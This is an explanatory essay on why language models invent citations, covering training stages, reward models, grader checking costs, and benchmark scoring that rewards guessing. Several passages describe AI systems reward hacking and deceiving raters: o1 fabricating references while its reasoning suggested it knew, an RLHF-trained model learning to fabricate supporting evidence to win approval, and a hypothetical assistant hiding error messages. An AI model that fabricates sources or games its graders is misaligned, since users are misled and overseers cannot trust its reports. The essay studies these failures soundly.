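# Why preference training and graders fail to penalize fabricated references

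## What fabricated references are and how models are trained and graded

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fabricated references when people ask them for sources or for text that needs sources. These references have appeared in court filings, government reports and scientific journals. An early and well-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York fined lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 after counsel used ChatGPT for legal research. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of such incidents, lists ten fabrications of case law and seven misrepresentations in that matter.

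### Four outcomes

Fabrication and misrepresentation are different failures, and a check that catches one can miss the other. For example, Do, Lee and Hwang presented a method called ContrastiveMix at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2024. Their paper is about searching for documents across languages. An author could cite the paper correctly or make one of three errors.

| Outcome | Example |
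|---|---|
| Real and supporting reference | Do, Lee and Hwang, NAACL 2024, as the source for a claim about searching across languages |
| Real work with a wrong detail | The same paper with the year 2023 |
| Unsupported citation | The same paper, correctly described, as the source for a claim about speech recognition |
| Fabricated reference | Lin, Chen and Liu, "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming Code-mixing Dilemmas in Multilingual Spoken Language Understanding", NAACL 2024 |

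The last entry is a real example from a posted paper. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found it while checking the reference lists of 50 recent surveys of research on language models. Nine of the thirteen fabricated references in those surveys combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. A reference that joins a real title to the wrong authors therefore also counts as fabricated, since no publication matches it.

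The line between a fabricated reference and a real one with wrong details is blurry. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, describes a model with web search that cited a real paper but changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for reference checkers, labels any citation with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated, while İlter classed an entry as only a metadata error even though it altered both the title of a well-known paper and its first author's given name. Rates from different studies are therefore not interchangeable. The choice of definition can matter a good deal, because wrong details may be more common than references to papers that don't exist. In a test of three chatbots on medical questions, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) found wrong details in 232 of 7,676 references to real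 studies, compared with 23 references that led to no publication.

Unsupported citations are older than language models. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a manual check of the scholarly literature which found that 25.4% of all citations misstated their source in some way, and 11.9% of all citations misstated it seriously. Looking up the title doesn't catch these errors, because the cited work exists.

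### Why references are a good test of honesty

Whether a cited paper exists is a yes-or-no question that anyone with access to a library catalogue can usually settle, while most of what a chatbot writes takes some expertise to judge.

Fabricated references are hard to spot by reading alone. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, examined one invented reference, to a supposed 2022 article on single-session mental health interventions by Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on single-session interventions, and the other two have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like the journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere. A psychologist could read the reference without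 noticing anything wrong. A dental journal printed a garbled reference to work by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who noticed it himself after Google Scholar automatically alerted him to a new citation.

A grader has little evidence from an answer alone of whether its references are real, but can almost always find out by looking them up. This makes references unusually useful for studying honesty in models, because researchers can have the same answer graded with and without checking and compare the results. For most other kinds of false statement, they would first have to agree on what is true.

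### Who grades the model, stage by stage

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage has its own grader, meaning the person, program or text used to score the model's output. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good guide to these stages because the institute released the data for each one.

Training starts with text prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Olmo 3 trained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and computer code in the main part of this stage. No person takes part in the grading. The model's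 predictions are checked only against the wording of the document, and the model never composes a reference that somebody then tries to find.

A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains that a base model given a question tends to continue the text instead of answering. The later stages, which turn it into an assistant, are together called post-training.

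Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests and is graded token by token, as before. In some early systems, human labellers supplied the examples. Most of the examples for Olmo 3's reasoning version came from other language models. Its developers filtered them by running code against tests and dropping incomplete or repetitive answers, but they list no filter that looks up references. If an example answer includes an invented reference, the model gets a better grade for reproducing it.

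Preference training comes next and pushes the model towards answers that won in a comparison. In the classic version, a human rater ranks two or more answers to the same prompt. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers use their rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes a newer method, direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of compared answers. Many developers have also replaced the rater with an automated judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade answers using written instructions rather than trained on past verdicts as a reward model is.

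For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, its developers collected answers to 200,000 prompts from a large model and a very small one, and always labelled the large model's answer as the preferred one, without anyone comparing the two. For the chat version, they combined 125,000 such pairs with 125,000 that a GPT model had judged, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Under the large-versus-small method, the large model's answer is labelled as preferred even if it contains a fabricated reference.

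The last stage is reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a scoring procedure grades each, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. In Olmo 3, the adjustment for each answer is its score minus the average, so scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give adjustments of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If all the answers score the same, there is no adjustment, and the developers discard the group.

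For mathematics, the scorer is a program that compares the result with an answer key, and for code it is a set of tests. Persuasive writing doesn't affect either score. Neither method suits a request for five papers on childhood asthma. For open-ended requests like this, Olmo 3 uses an automated judge, which scores quality from 0 to 1 without an answer key. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses a similar split. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the model being trained acts as the judge and follows a rubric, or list of criteria.

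*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a model judge that receives the user's question, the model's response and a single criterion. The judge answers yes, part or no, and the reward is a weighted sum of these verdicts. A criterion could be whether the response cites relevant studies. The inputs don't show whether those studies exist, so the judge can rely only on what it retained from its training, just as a human rater who doesn't use a search engine must rely on memory.

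### How many fabricated references reach print

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count so far. They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

Their procedure looks only for titles that do not exist. It extracts the title from each reference and searches for it in an index built on two scholarly databases, which matches 95.1% of references. A language model then removes entries that are not academic works, such as news items, and corrects titles that the software cut in the wrong place. After a second search, 1.54% remain unmatched. The procedure then searches for these on Google Scholar, and the references it does not find there form the final pool.

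Many references in that pool are real, because databases have gaps and software misreads bibliographies. Both problems existed before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fabricated. They treat the unmatched rate up to late 2022, which was fairly stable, as ordinary error and count only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gave an estimate of 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

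The estimate depends on the assumption that ordinary errors did not also increase after 2022. ArXiv subfields with stronger signs of machine-written prose also had more of the excess (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the estimate. The method probably undercounts fabricated references, because a real title with false authors passes the test.

The caution about ordinary error is well founded. İlter's first attempt at an audit put the rate of untraceable citations in the 50 surveys at 17.0%, but re-examination showed that none of those citations was fabricated. Most were real works whose identifiers or titles the software had garbled while reading PDF files. İlter then worked from the surveys' source files, checked doubtful cases by hand, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. That is lower than the arXiv figure from Zhao and colleagues but of the same order, which is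 reassuring because the two methods have little in common. The two audits differ on how fabricated references are distributed. Eleven of İlter's thirteen were in two papers, while the larger audit found them thinly scattered across many, but 50 papers are too few to overturn that finding.

A third count, published by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in a letter to *The Lancet*, was much lower. They identified just over 4,000 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which invented papers often lack. The trend still agrees with the larger audit. One in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references,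 says analysis* (2026).

Moderators and journal editors stop only a minority of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found far more non-existent references in them than in accepted ones, yet they estimate that 78.8% of all non-existent references got past moderation. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained after peer review and editing. Editors and reviewers are also graders in a sense, and they too mostly read without looking up the references.

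All these figures describe what authors left in their papers. They are no measure of how often models fabricate, for which Zhao and colleagues cite experiments with results anywhere from 19.9% to 91.4% of the references a model generates, and they cannot show why models do it. Researchers have offered four explanations:

- Graders in post-training seldom look references up, so an invented reference scores as well as a real one and better than none.
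- The tests by which developers rank models give credit for a lucky guess and nothing for abstention, meaning an admission that one does not know, so models that guess come out ahead.
- A model has a capacity limit: it has not stored the details of rarely mentioned works, or cannot tell the true details from similar ones, and fills the gap with something plausible.
- The example answers in supervised fine-tuning supply sources whenever a user asks for them, and the model learns to do likewise whether or not it has a real source to give.

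## The view that fabrication pays because nobody checks

According to the incentive explanation, models fabricate references because graders seldom look them up. If an invented reference scores better than no reference, training will make models invent references more often.

### Looking sourced and being sourced

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in measure, or proxy, while doing worse on the true measure it stands in for. In a well-known case, a program trained to play a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some behaviour has a higher average score than another on the proxy but a lower one on the true measure.

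For references, the true measure is whether an answer is sourced, and the proxy is whether it looks sourced. Naboulsi (2026) argues in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that these differ only when somebody checks. Suppose a user asks for a source and the model can respond in three ways. The numbers are made up, and only their order matters.

| Answer | Value to the user | Score from a grader who doesn't check |
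|---|---|---|
| Real, supporting reference | 1 | 1 |
| Admission that it has no reference | 0 | 0 |
| Fabricated reference | −1 | 1 |

The score is hackable because the grader scores a fabricated reference higher than an admission that the model has no reference to give, even though the admission is better for the user. The grader also can't tell a real reference from a fabricated one, but that alone wouldn't make the score hackable, since it only means the two get the same score.

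*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed scoring rule from reward hacking that exploits bugs in the training environment. Fabricating references exploits a flawed scoring rule, and the usual fix for that is to change what earns the reward.

### What a check costs

This explanation depends on graders mostly not checking references, and checking is slow. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, hired people to judge answers from four chatbots with web search. Judging an answer with citations took about four minutes, and the researchers paid $1.00 for each, compared with $0.38 for an answer without any. Those citations were links the annotators could open. Finding a journal article from an author and a title usually takes longer, and establishing that it doesn't exist takes longer still.

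Commercial raters have worked under tighter limits. In 2023 Google told contractors to grade answers from Bard, its chatbot at the time, using what they already knew or a quick web search, and said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Some tasks allowed three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. A contractor who rated answers from Google's later model, Gemini, told *The Guardian* in 2025 that the limit for each task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, in which the contractor had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. (Casilli (2025) reposted the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.) Looking up five references at two minutes each would take ten of those 15 minutes.

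These reports concern one company, and according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google says that raters' feedback does not directly affect its models. The reports also describe raters who do some checking, so the incentive explanation can't depend on nobody checking. Its proponents need to specify how much checking would be enough to discourage fabrication.

### How votes become a reward

A reward model turns raters' choices between answers into scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that developers usually build it on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

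P(A preferred to B) = s(r_A − r_B), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded votes as closely as possible. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged.

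We can use this formula to calculate a break-even rate of checking. Consider two answers of equal quality, one with a fabricated reference and one with no reference. Suppose, for illustration, that a visible reference adds 0.2 to an answer's score and that a rater who discovers the fabrication subtracts 2.

- If the rater doesn't check, the answer with the fabricated reference leads by 0.2 and wins with probability s(0.2) = 0.550.
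- If the rater checks, it trails by 1.8 and wins with probability s(−1.8) = 0.142.

When raters check a share c of these comparisons, the fabricated reference wins 0.550(1 − c) + 0.142c of them. It wins more than half unless raters check at least 0.050/0.408, or about 12%, of the comparisons.

A harsher penalty barely lowers the break-even rate of checking. Even if a discovered fabrication lost every time, raters would still have to check about 9% of these comparisons. The size of the bonus matters much more. With a bonus of 1 and the same penalty of 2, the break-even rate is 50%.

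Training can act on a lead as small as 0.2. Suppose that three of four answers to a prompt contain a fabricated reference and score 0.2, while the fourth admits to having no reference and scores 0. The average is 0.15. Olmo 3's rule subtracts that average from each score, so the three fabrications get +0.05 each and the admission gets −0.15. If that happens on thousands of prompts, the model will learn to stop admitting that it has no reference.

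Reward models do learn bonuses for surface features, though whether references get one is an empirical question. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) treats formatting patterns the way the example above treats references, adding a term for them to the quality term in the same pairwise formula. For *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers trained a standard reward model on data they had deliberately biased towards certain formats. It then favoured bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. A win rate of 89% corresponds to a lead of about 2.1, ten times the bonus assumed here. Because the researchers planted the bias, this result indicates how large such a bonus can get but doesn't estimate the bonus references get in practice.

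### Rare fabrications and rarer checks

The 12% threshold applies only to comparisons that contain a fabricated reference, and these may be a small part of the data. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 comparisons set an answer with a fabricated reference against an equally good answer with none. If raters check 5% of comparisons, they catch 15 of these fabrications, so only 15 of the 10,000 comparisons carry any penalty for fabrication.

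Those 15 are also hard to learn from. At the win rates above, the fabricated reference wins about 159 of its 300 comparisons and loses 141. About 13 of the losses come from comparisons that a rater checked. In the other 128, the rater liked the rival better. A vote records which answer won but not why, so the data doesn't distinguish the 13 from the 128. The formula fitted to these votes still gives a fabricated reference a lead of about 0.12 over no reference, so the checks reduce the bonus but don't turn it into a penalty.

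The problem gets worse if the reward model can't tell real references from fabricated ones by their wording. The reward model will then spread the small discount over both kinds, so a model that cites real work will also lose a little reward.

Developers can improve these odds without adding checks by checking only comparisons that contain references. Checking 5% of 10,000 comparisons takes 500 checks, most of them on answers with no references. If 2,000 of the comparisons contain references, the same 500 checks would cover a quarter of them, which is twice the break-even rate. *From Lists to Emojis* deals with a similar shortage of examples. Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of responses, and the paper's method skips the correction for batches of data in which the pattern never occurs.

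### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that graders cause fabrication may mean only that graders don't punish fabricated references. Or they may mean, more strongly, that graders reward them, so that inventing a reference scores higher than admitting to having none. Only the stronger claim describes reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it.

| | Weak claim: graders don't punish fabrication | Strong claim: graders reward fabrication |
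|---|---|---|
| Raters | Give the same verdict on a real and a fabricated reference | Also prefer an answer with a fabricated reference to the same answer with none |
| Training stages | Preference training leaves fabrication roughly where earlier stages put it | Fabrication rises during preference training and reinforcement learning |
| Remedies | Graders must check references and penalise the fabricated ones | Taking away the bonus for unchecked references would help even without checks |

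Evidence that raters overlook bad references supports the weak claim that graders don't penalize fabrication, but it doesn't show that they reward it, which is the strong claim. For instance, Liu and colleagues found that the chatbots whose answers people rated most useful tended to have the least accurate citations, though the study compared only four systems. If graders are indifferent to fabrication, something else must make the model fabricate, such as example answers full of sources.

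The strong claim offers a reason why models would fabricate references, and it is easier to refute. If fabrication doesn't rise once preference training begins, that is strong evidence against the claim. A rise wouldn't prove it, because preference training also makes models more obedient, and an obedient model asked for sources may invent some without being rewarded for fabricating them. Naboulsi, who compared models at successive stages of training, considers obedience the main alternative explanation and calls reward hacking possible but unproven.

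Removing the bonus also has drawbacks. When researchers studying format bias removed every biased example from the training data, the resulting reward model did substantially worse on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. A grader that ignores references altogether would also fail to reward real ones, which are useful to readers.

The strong claim also depends on how much raters trust what they can't see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed raters who see only part of what a model has done and judge the rest by their beliefs. In one example, an assistant hides the error messages from a failed software installation. A rater who assumes that no error messages means the installation succeeded will reward the assistant for hiding them. The researchers proved that training on such ratings favours whatever looks best given the rater's beliefs, even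 when something else would have been better.

The checking calculation leaves out the effect of sceptical raters. If a rater thinks a reference is real with probability b, its expected contribution under the illustrative scores used earlier is 0.2b − 1.8(1 − b), which is positive only if b is above 0.9. A rater who suspects that more than one reference in ten is fabricated would therefore give no bonus, even without looking anything up. But such a rater would apply the same suspicion to real references, which would teach a model to cite less rather than to cite honestly.

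### No intent to deceive

This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever process inside the model produced them. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation", but they define it by how far the rater overestimates the model's work, not by the model's aims. Naboulsi likewise disclaims any finding of deception and points out that a model may fabricate references without representing the difference between real and invented ones.

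Some models do appear to be aware that they are fabricating. OpenAI (2024) searched for deception in 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts from o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. An automated monitor flagged 43 responses in which the model had made something up and its written reasoning suggested it knew. Most of these involved requests for references that the model couldn't look up. OpenAI said that reward hacking during preference training was a plausible source of deceptive behaviour, and that it had found no deceit for any purpose beyond satisfying the user's request.

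*Why is o1 so deceptive*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that inventing references hardly satisfies a user who asks for them, since the user wants real ones and o1 acknowledges this when asked. It suggested training to give plausible answers as a possible cause. One commenter doubted that o1 knew its references were invented, since a model that can't open web pages may still remember many real addresses. The incentive explanation doesn't depend on whether o1 knew, because an unchecked reference earns the same score either way.

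### When a real reference is available

A good objection to this view is that a model that can give a real reference gains nothing by inventing one. In the worked example, both references earn the 0.2, so without a check each wins half the time. With a check, the fabricated one scores 2 lower and wins only 12% of the time. Any checking, however rare, therefore favors the real reference.

The objection is correct, and it limits the explanation. The incentive to fabricate exists only when the model would otherwise have no reference to give, as with obscure topics or questions that nobody has studied. It should also weaken when a model can search for documents while it answers, since the model can then usually find a real reference.

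In a disputed experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. With a reward model built on general human preferences, approval from raters who had three minutes per question rose by 9.4 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Among other things, the model learned to fabricate supporting evidence.

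Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and reported the results in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the software cut them to 482, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model didn't get the story at all, so it couldn't check the answers. When the critics gave both models the full stories, used a newer model and added a prompt to reason first, accuracy rose with the reward. Cutting the stories again in this new set-up lowered accuracy, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

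Wen and colleagues replied that real raters often lack the time to read long documents. This defence is weak for stories, because a developer can provide the full text, but stronger for references. A model answering from memory about an obscure subject, with a grader who doesn't search, is in much the same position as the model with the truncated stories. The incentive explanation therefore depends on the capacity limit to predict when a model will lack a real reference. According to the incentive explanation, what the model does then depends on whether its graders prefer an invented reference to an admission that it has none.

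## The view that test scoring rewards guessing

Checking references would not by itself stop models from inventing them. Suppose a grader looks up every reference and gives one point for a real one and nothing for a fabricated one. If the model also earns nothing for admitting that it has no reference, it will score higher on average by guessing, because a guess is occasionally right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing, so developers who compete on those tests end up with models that guess. Three of its four authors were at OpenAI and one was at Georgia Tech. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Both versions also prove that text prediction alone produces some false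 statements. The argument about scoring is meant to explain why post-training doesn't remove them.

### When a guess pays

One example in the preprint resembles a request for a reference. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university and a date that was off by one year. The other two also made up titles, and one placed the degree at Harvard in 2005 and the other at MIT in 2007.

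Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever p is above zero. The formal proof assumes that some possible answer would count as correct, so at least one guess must have a chance above zero of being right.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues set the cost of a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score of answering is then

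p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Say a model half-remembers a paper and has a 20% chance of getting the reference right:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of giving the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 |

(The preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.) A tester can get the same result without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining. At t = 0.75, the model would then average 0.2 points for giving the reference and always get 0.75 for abstaining.

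In the incentive explanation, the grader couldn't tell a fabricated reference from a real one, so more checking would help. Here, the grader can already identify wrong answers but doesn't deduct points for them. According to the preprint, giving the model a search engine doesn't change that, because the scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search is inconclusive.

### What the popular tests count

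To find out how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score, as they stood in June 2025. Between them the leaderboards used ten benchmarks, or standard tests:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which are multiple-choice tests
- BBH, a set of reasoning tasks with multiple-choice or exact answers
- Omni-MATH and the hardest part of MATH
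- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format
- SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions
- WildBench, which uses requests from real chatbot users

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". WildBench might give some, because a language model scores its answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric. But the rubric assigns 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An answer that admits not knowing could therefore easily score below one that makes something up. The WildBench result matters more for references than the other nine, because WildBench is the only one of the ten that resembles ordinary chatbot use.

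Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. The sample also leaves out exceptions, such as a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. That test is part of HELM, a large collection of tests behind another of the leaderboards. Still, anyone can look up how a benchmark awards its points, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) also found no reward for declining in four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K).

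### Two models with similar accuracy

The clearest illustration comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compared a newer small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, with an older one, o4-mini. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the same questions twice, the second time telling them that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess.

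| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature* version | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature* version, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

A leaderboard that counts right answers would put o4-mini ahead in both ordinary runs, although it gave roughly three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. A small penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. On the *Nature* figures, GPT-5-mini is ahead if the penalty is more than about 0.08 of a point per wrong answer.

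When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9, so roughly 9% of the answers it had been holding back were right. Declining to answer had mostly prevented errors, but it had also lowered the model's accuracy score.

These figures also indicate that accuracy scoring doesn't force a developer to ship a model that guesses. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini when many leaderboards ranked models by accuracy, yet by default the model declined more questions than it answered. OpenAI itself writes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations do influence which training data and methods developers keep, though, and a method that reduces errors but lowers accuracy by a few points is harder to adopt.

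### Why not just add a hallucination test?

Researchers have already built many tests of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think these can't do much while the main tests reward guessing. One extra test can fix a chatbot's overuse of the opening word "Certainly", they argue, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But a model that declines to answer when unsure may score better on one hallucination test and worse on dozens of others. They therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, as some school and university entrance exams did long ago when they began deducting marks for wrong answers.

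Changing the scoring means choosing a penalty for wrong answers, and no single penalty suits every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. The preprint proposed stating the penalty in the question, and the *Nature* version calls this an open rubric and tests it. A question might end with a note that correct answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The same model can then guess freely when the penalty is low and abstain more often when it is high. If the penalty is hidden, a model suited to one penalty will do badly under another, and developers can reasonably complain that the choice was arbitrary.

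For the experiment, Kalai and colleagues used a simple method to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table gives each model's average score per SimpleQA question without this method and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
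| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowers every model's score, so a developer who watches that number would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it raises every score. But it does so even when nobody tells the model about the penalty, so the gain comes more from the penalty itself than from telling the model about it. The method also raised scores by 0.01 or 0.02 with a stated penalty of zero. That result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers changed the method for this case so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

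With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but far too little. If models guessed only because the scoring rewarded it, telling them that it no longer did should have stopped them. Either guessing has become a habit that instructions only partly override, or the models estimate poorly when they are likely to be right.

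Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are unlike ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. Someone who asks for five papers on childhood asthma doesn't say how much a fabricated one would count against the answer. Their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) also don't cover hedged answers, such as a reference given with a warning that the year may be wrong.

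### Leaderboards that subtract points

Some leaderboards now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, with questions on law, health, business, software and other fields. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer, which is equivalent to the scoring rule with t = 0.5.

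When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. In a 2026 Artificial Analysis ranking from before the latest revision, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, answering 57% of questions correctly, but it came third with a score of 20, which implies that it answered about 37% incorrectly. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

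Ranking by accuracy alone would move Fable 5.1 above Carbon. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures work out to about 59% right and 5% wrong, so it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

Google's models have changed a great deal in this respect. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* lists 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis defines that rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, so about 40% of the model's answers were wrong. Compared with that model, Carbon's share of right answers was about 5 points higher and its share of wrong answers about 35 points lower. The two models were tested on slightly different versions of the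 test, but the revision lowered scores by only 2 points on average. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer. It is unclear whether the leaderboard contributed, because Google had other good reasons to want fewer errors.

In the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, a headline ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. Guessing can lower a model's index score even though accuracy has the larger weight, if the second part is simply 100% minus the hallucination rate. Suppose Carbon, on 1,000 questions, guessed at 100 more and got half of them right. Its accuracy would rise by 5 points, adding 0.5 to the index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 11% to about 26%, subtracting nearly 0.8.

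But two other tests in the index give a model no credit for admitting that it can't do a task. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, gives 0 to an attempt that fails any essential check, and Terminal-Bench-Science counts a task as passed only if every test passes. Together, the two have twice the weight of AA-Omniscience.

Artificial Analysis has also done what Kalai and colleagues asked for and reworked an existing benchmark. Its Decision Index includes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. It scores the probability p that a model attaches to its chosen answer:

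score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 52 points on average if it reports 20% confidence, 50 if it reports zero and 27.5 if it reports 90%. The formula gives the same score as awarding 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, averaged over every t from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 100. Averaging avoids having to decide which penalty is correct. But the index is mainly for "decision models", which choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. A model that writes a reading list doesn't attach a probability to each entry.

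### From exam questions to reading lists

None of the ten benchmarks in the review tests whether a model can produce a real bibliography. The scoring argument therefore explains fabricated references only if models learn to guess on exam questions and then also guess when asked for sources.

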